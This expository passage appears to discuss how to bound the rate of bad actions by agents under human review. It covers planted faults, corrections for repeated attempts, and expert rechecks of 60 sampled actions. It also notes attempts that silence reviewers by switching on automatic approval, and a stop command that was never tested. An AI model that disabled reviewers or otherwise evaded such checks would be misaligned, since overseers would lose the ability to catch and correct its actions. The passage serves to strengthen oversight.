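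Repeated attempts make this worse, because a company that keeps trying until nobody objects will eventually get a record without vetoes by luck. If all the attempts are equally good, we can correct for this by replacing the 3 in the formula with ln(20 × attempts), which is 4.1 for Project A and 9.0 for Project B. The limit rises to 1.6% for Project A, or about five bad actions, and to 30% for Project B, or about 90.

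The attempts may also differ in whether reviewers can object. Suppose one in 1,000 silences its reviewers completely, for instance by switching on automatic approval. The chance that the surviving attempt is one of these is at most about 0.3% for Project A and 40% for Project B. Project B's stop command is also untested, so an objection might have had no effect even if somebody had made one.

Project A's figures still depend on real faults being as easy to catch as planted ones. If reviewers catch real faults half as often, its limit doubles from 1.6% to 3.2%. If they can't see real faults at all, the planted faults provide no limit, and only the expert's recheck helps. If the expert finds no bad actions in a random sample of 60, that limits the share of bad actions to about 5%. This limit is looser, but it covers every fault the expert would recognise, including those the reviewers couldn't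 have seen.

Project B's work may be just as good as Project A's. If Project B's company also had an expert recheck 60 of the project's actions and none were bad, the same 5% limit would apply, no matter how little the project's reviewers had noticed.
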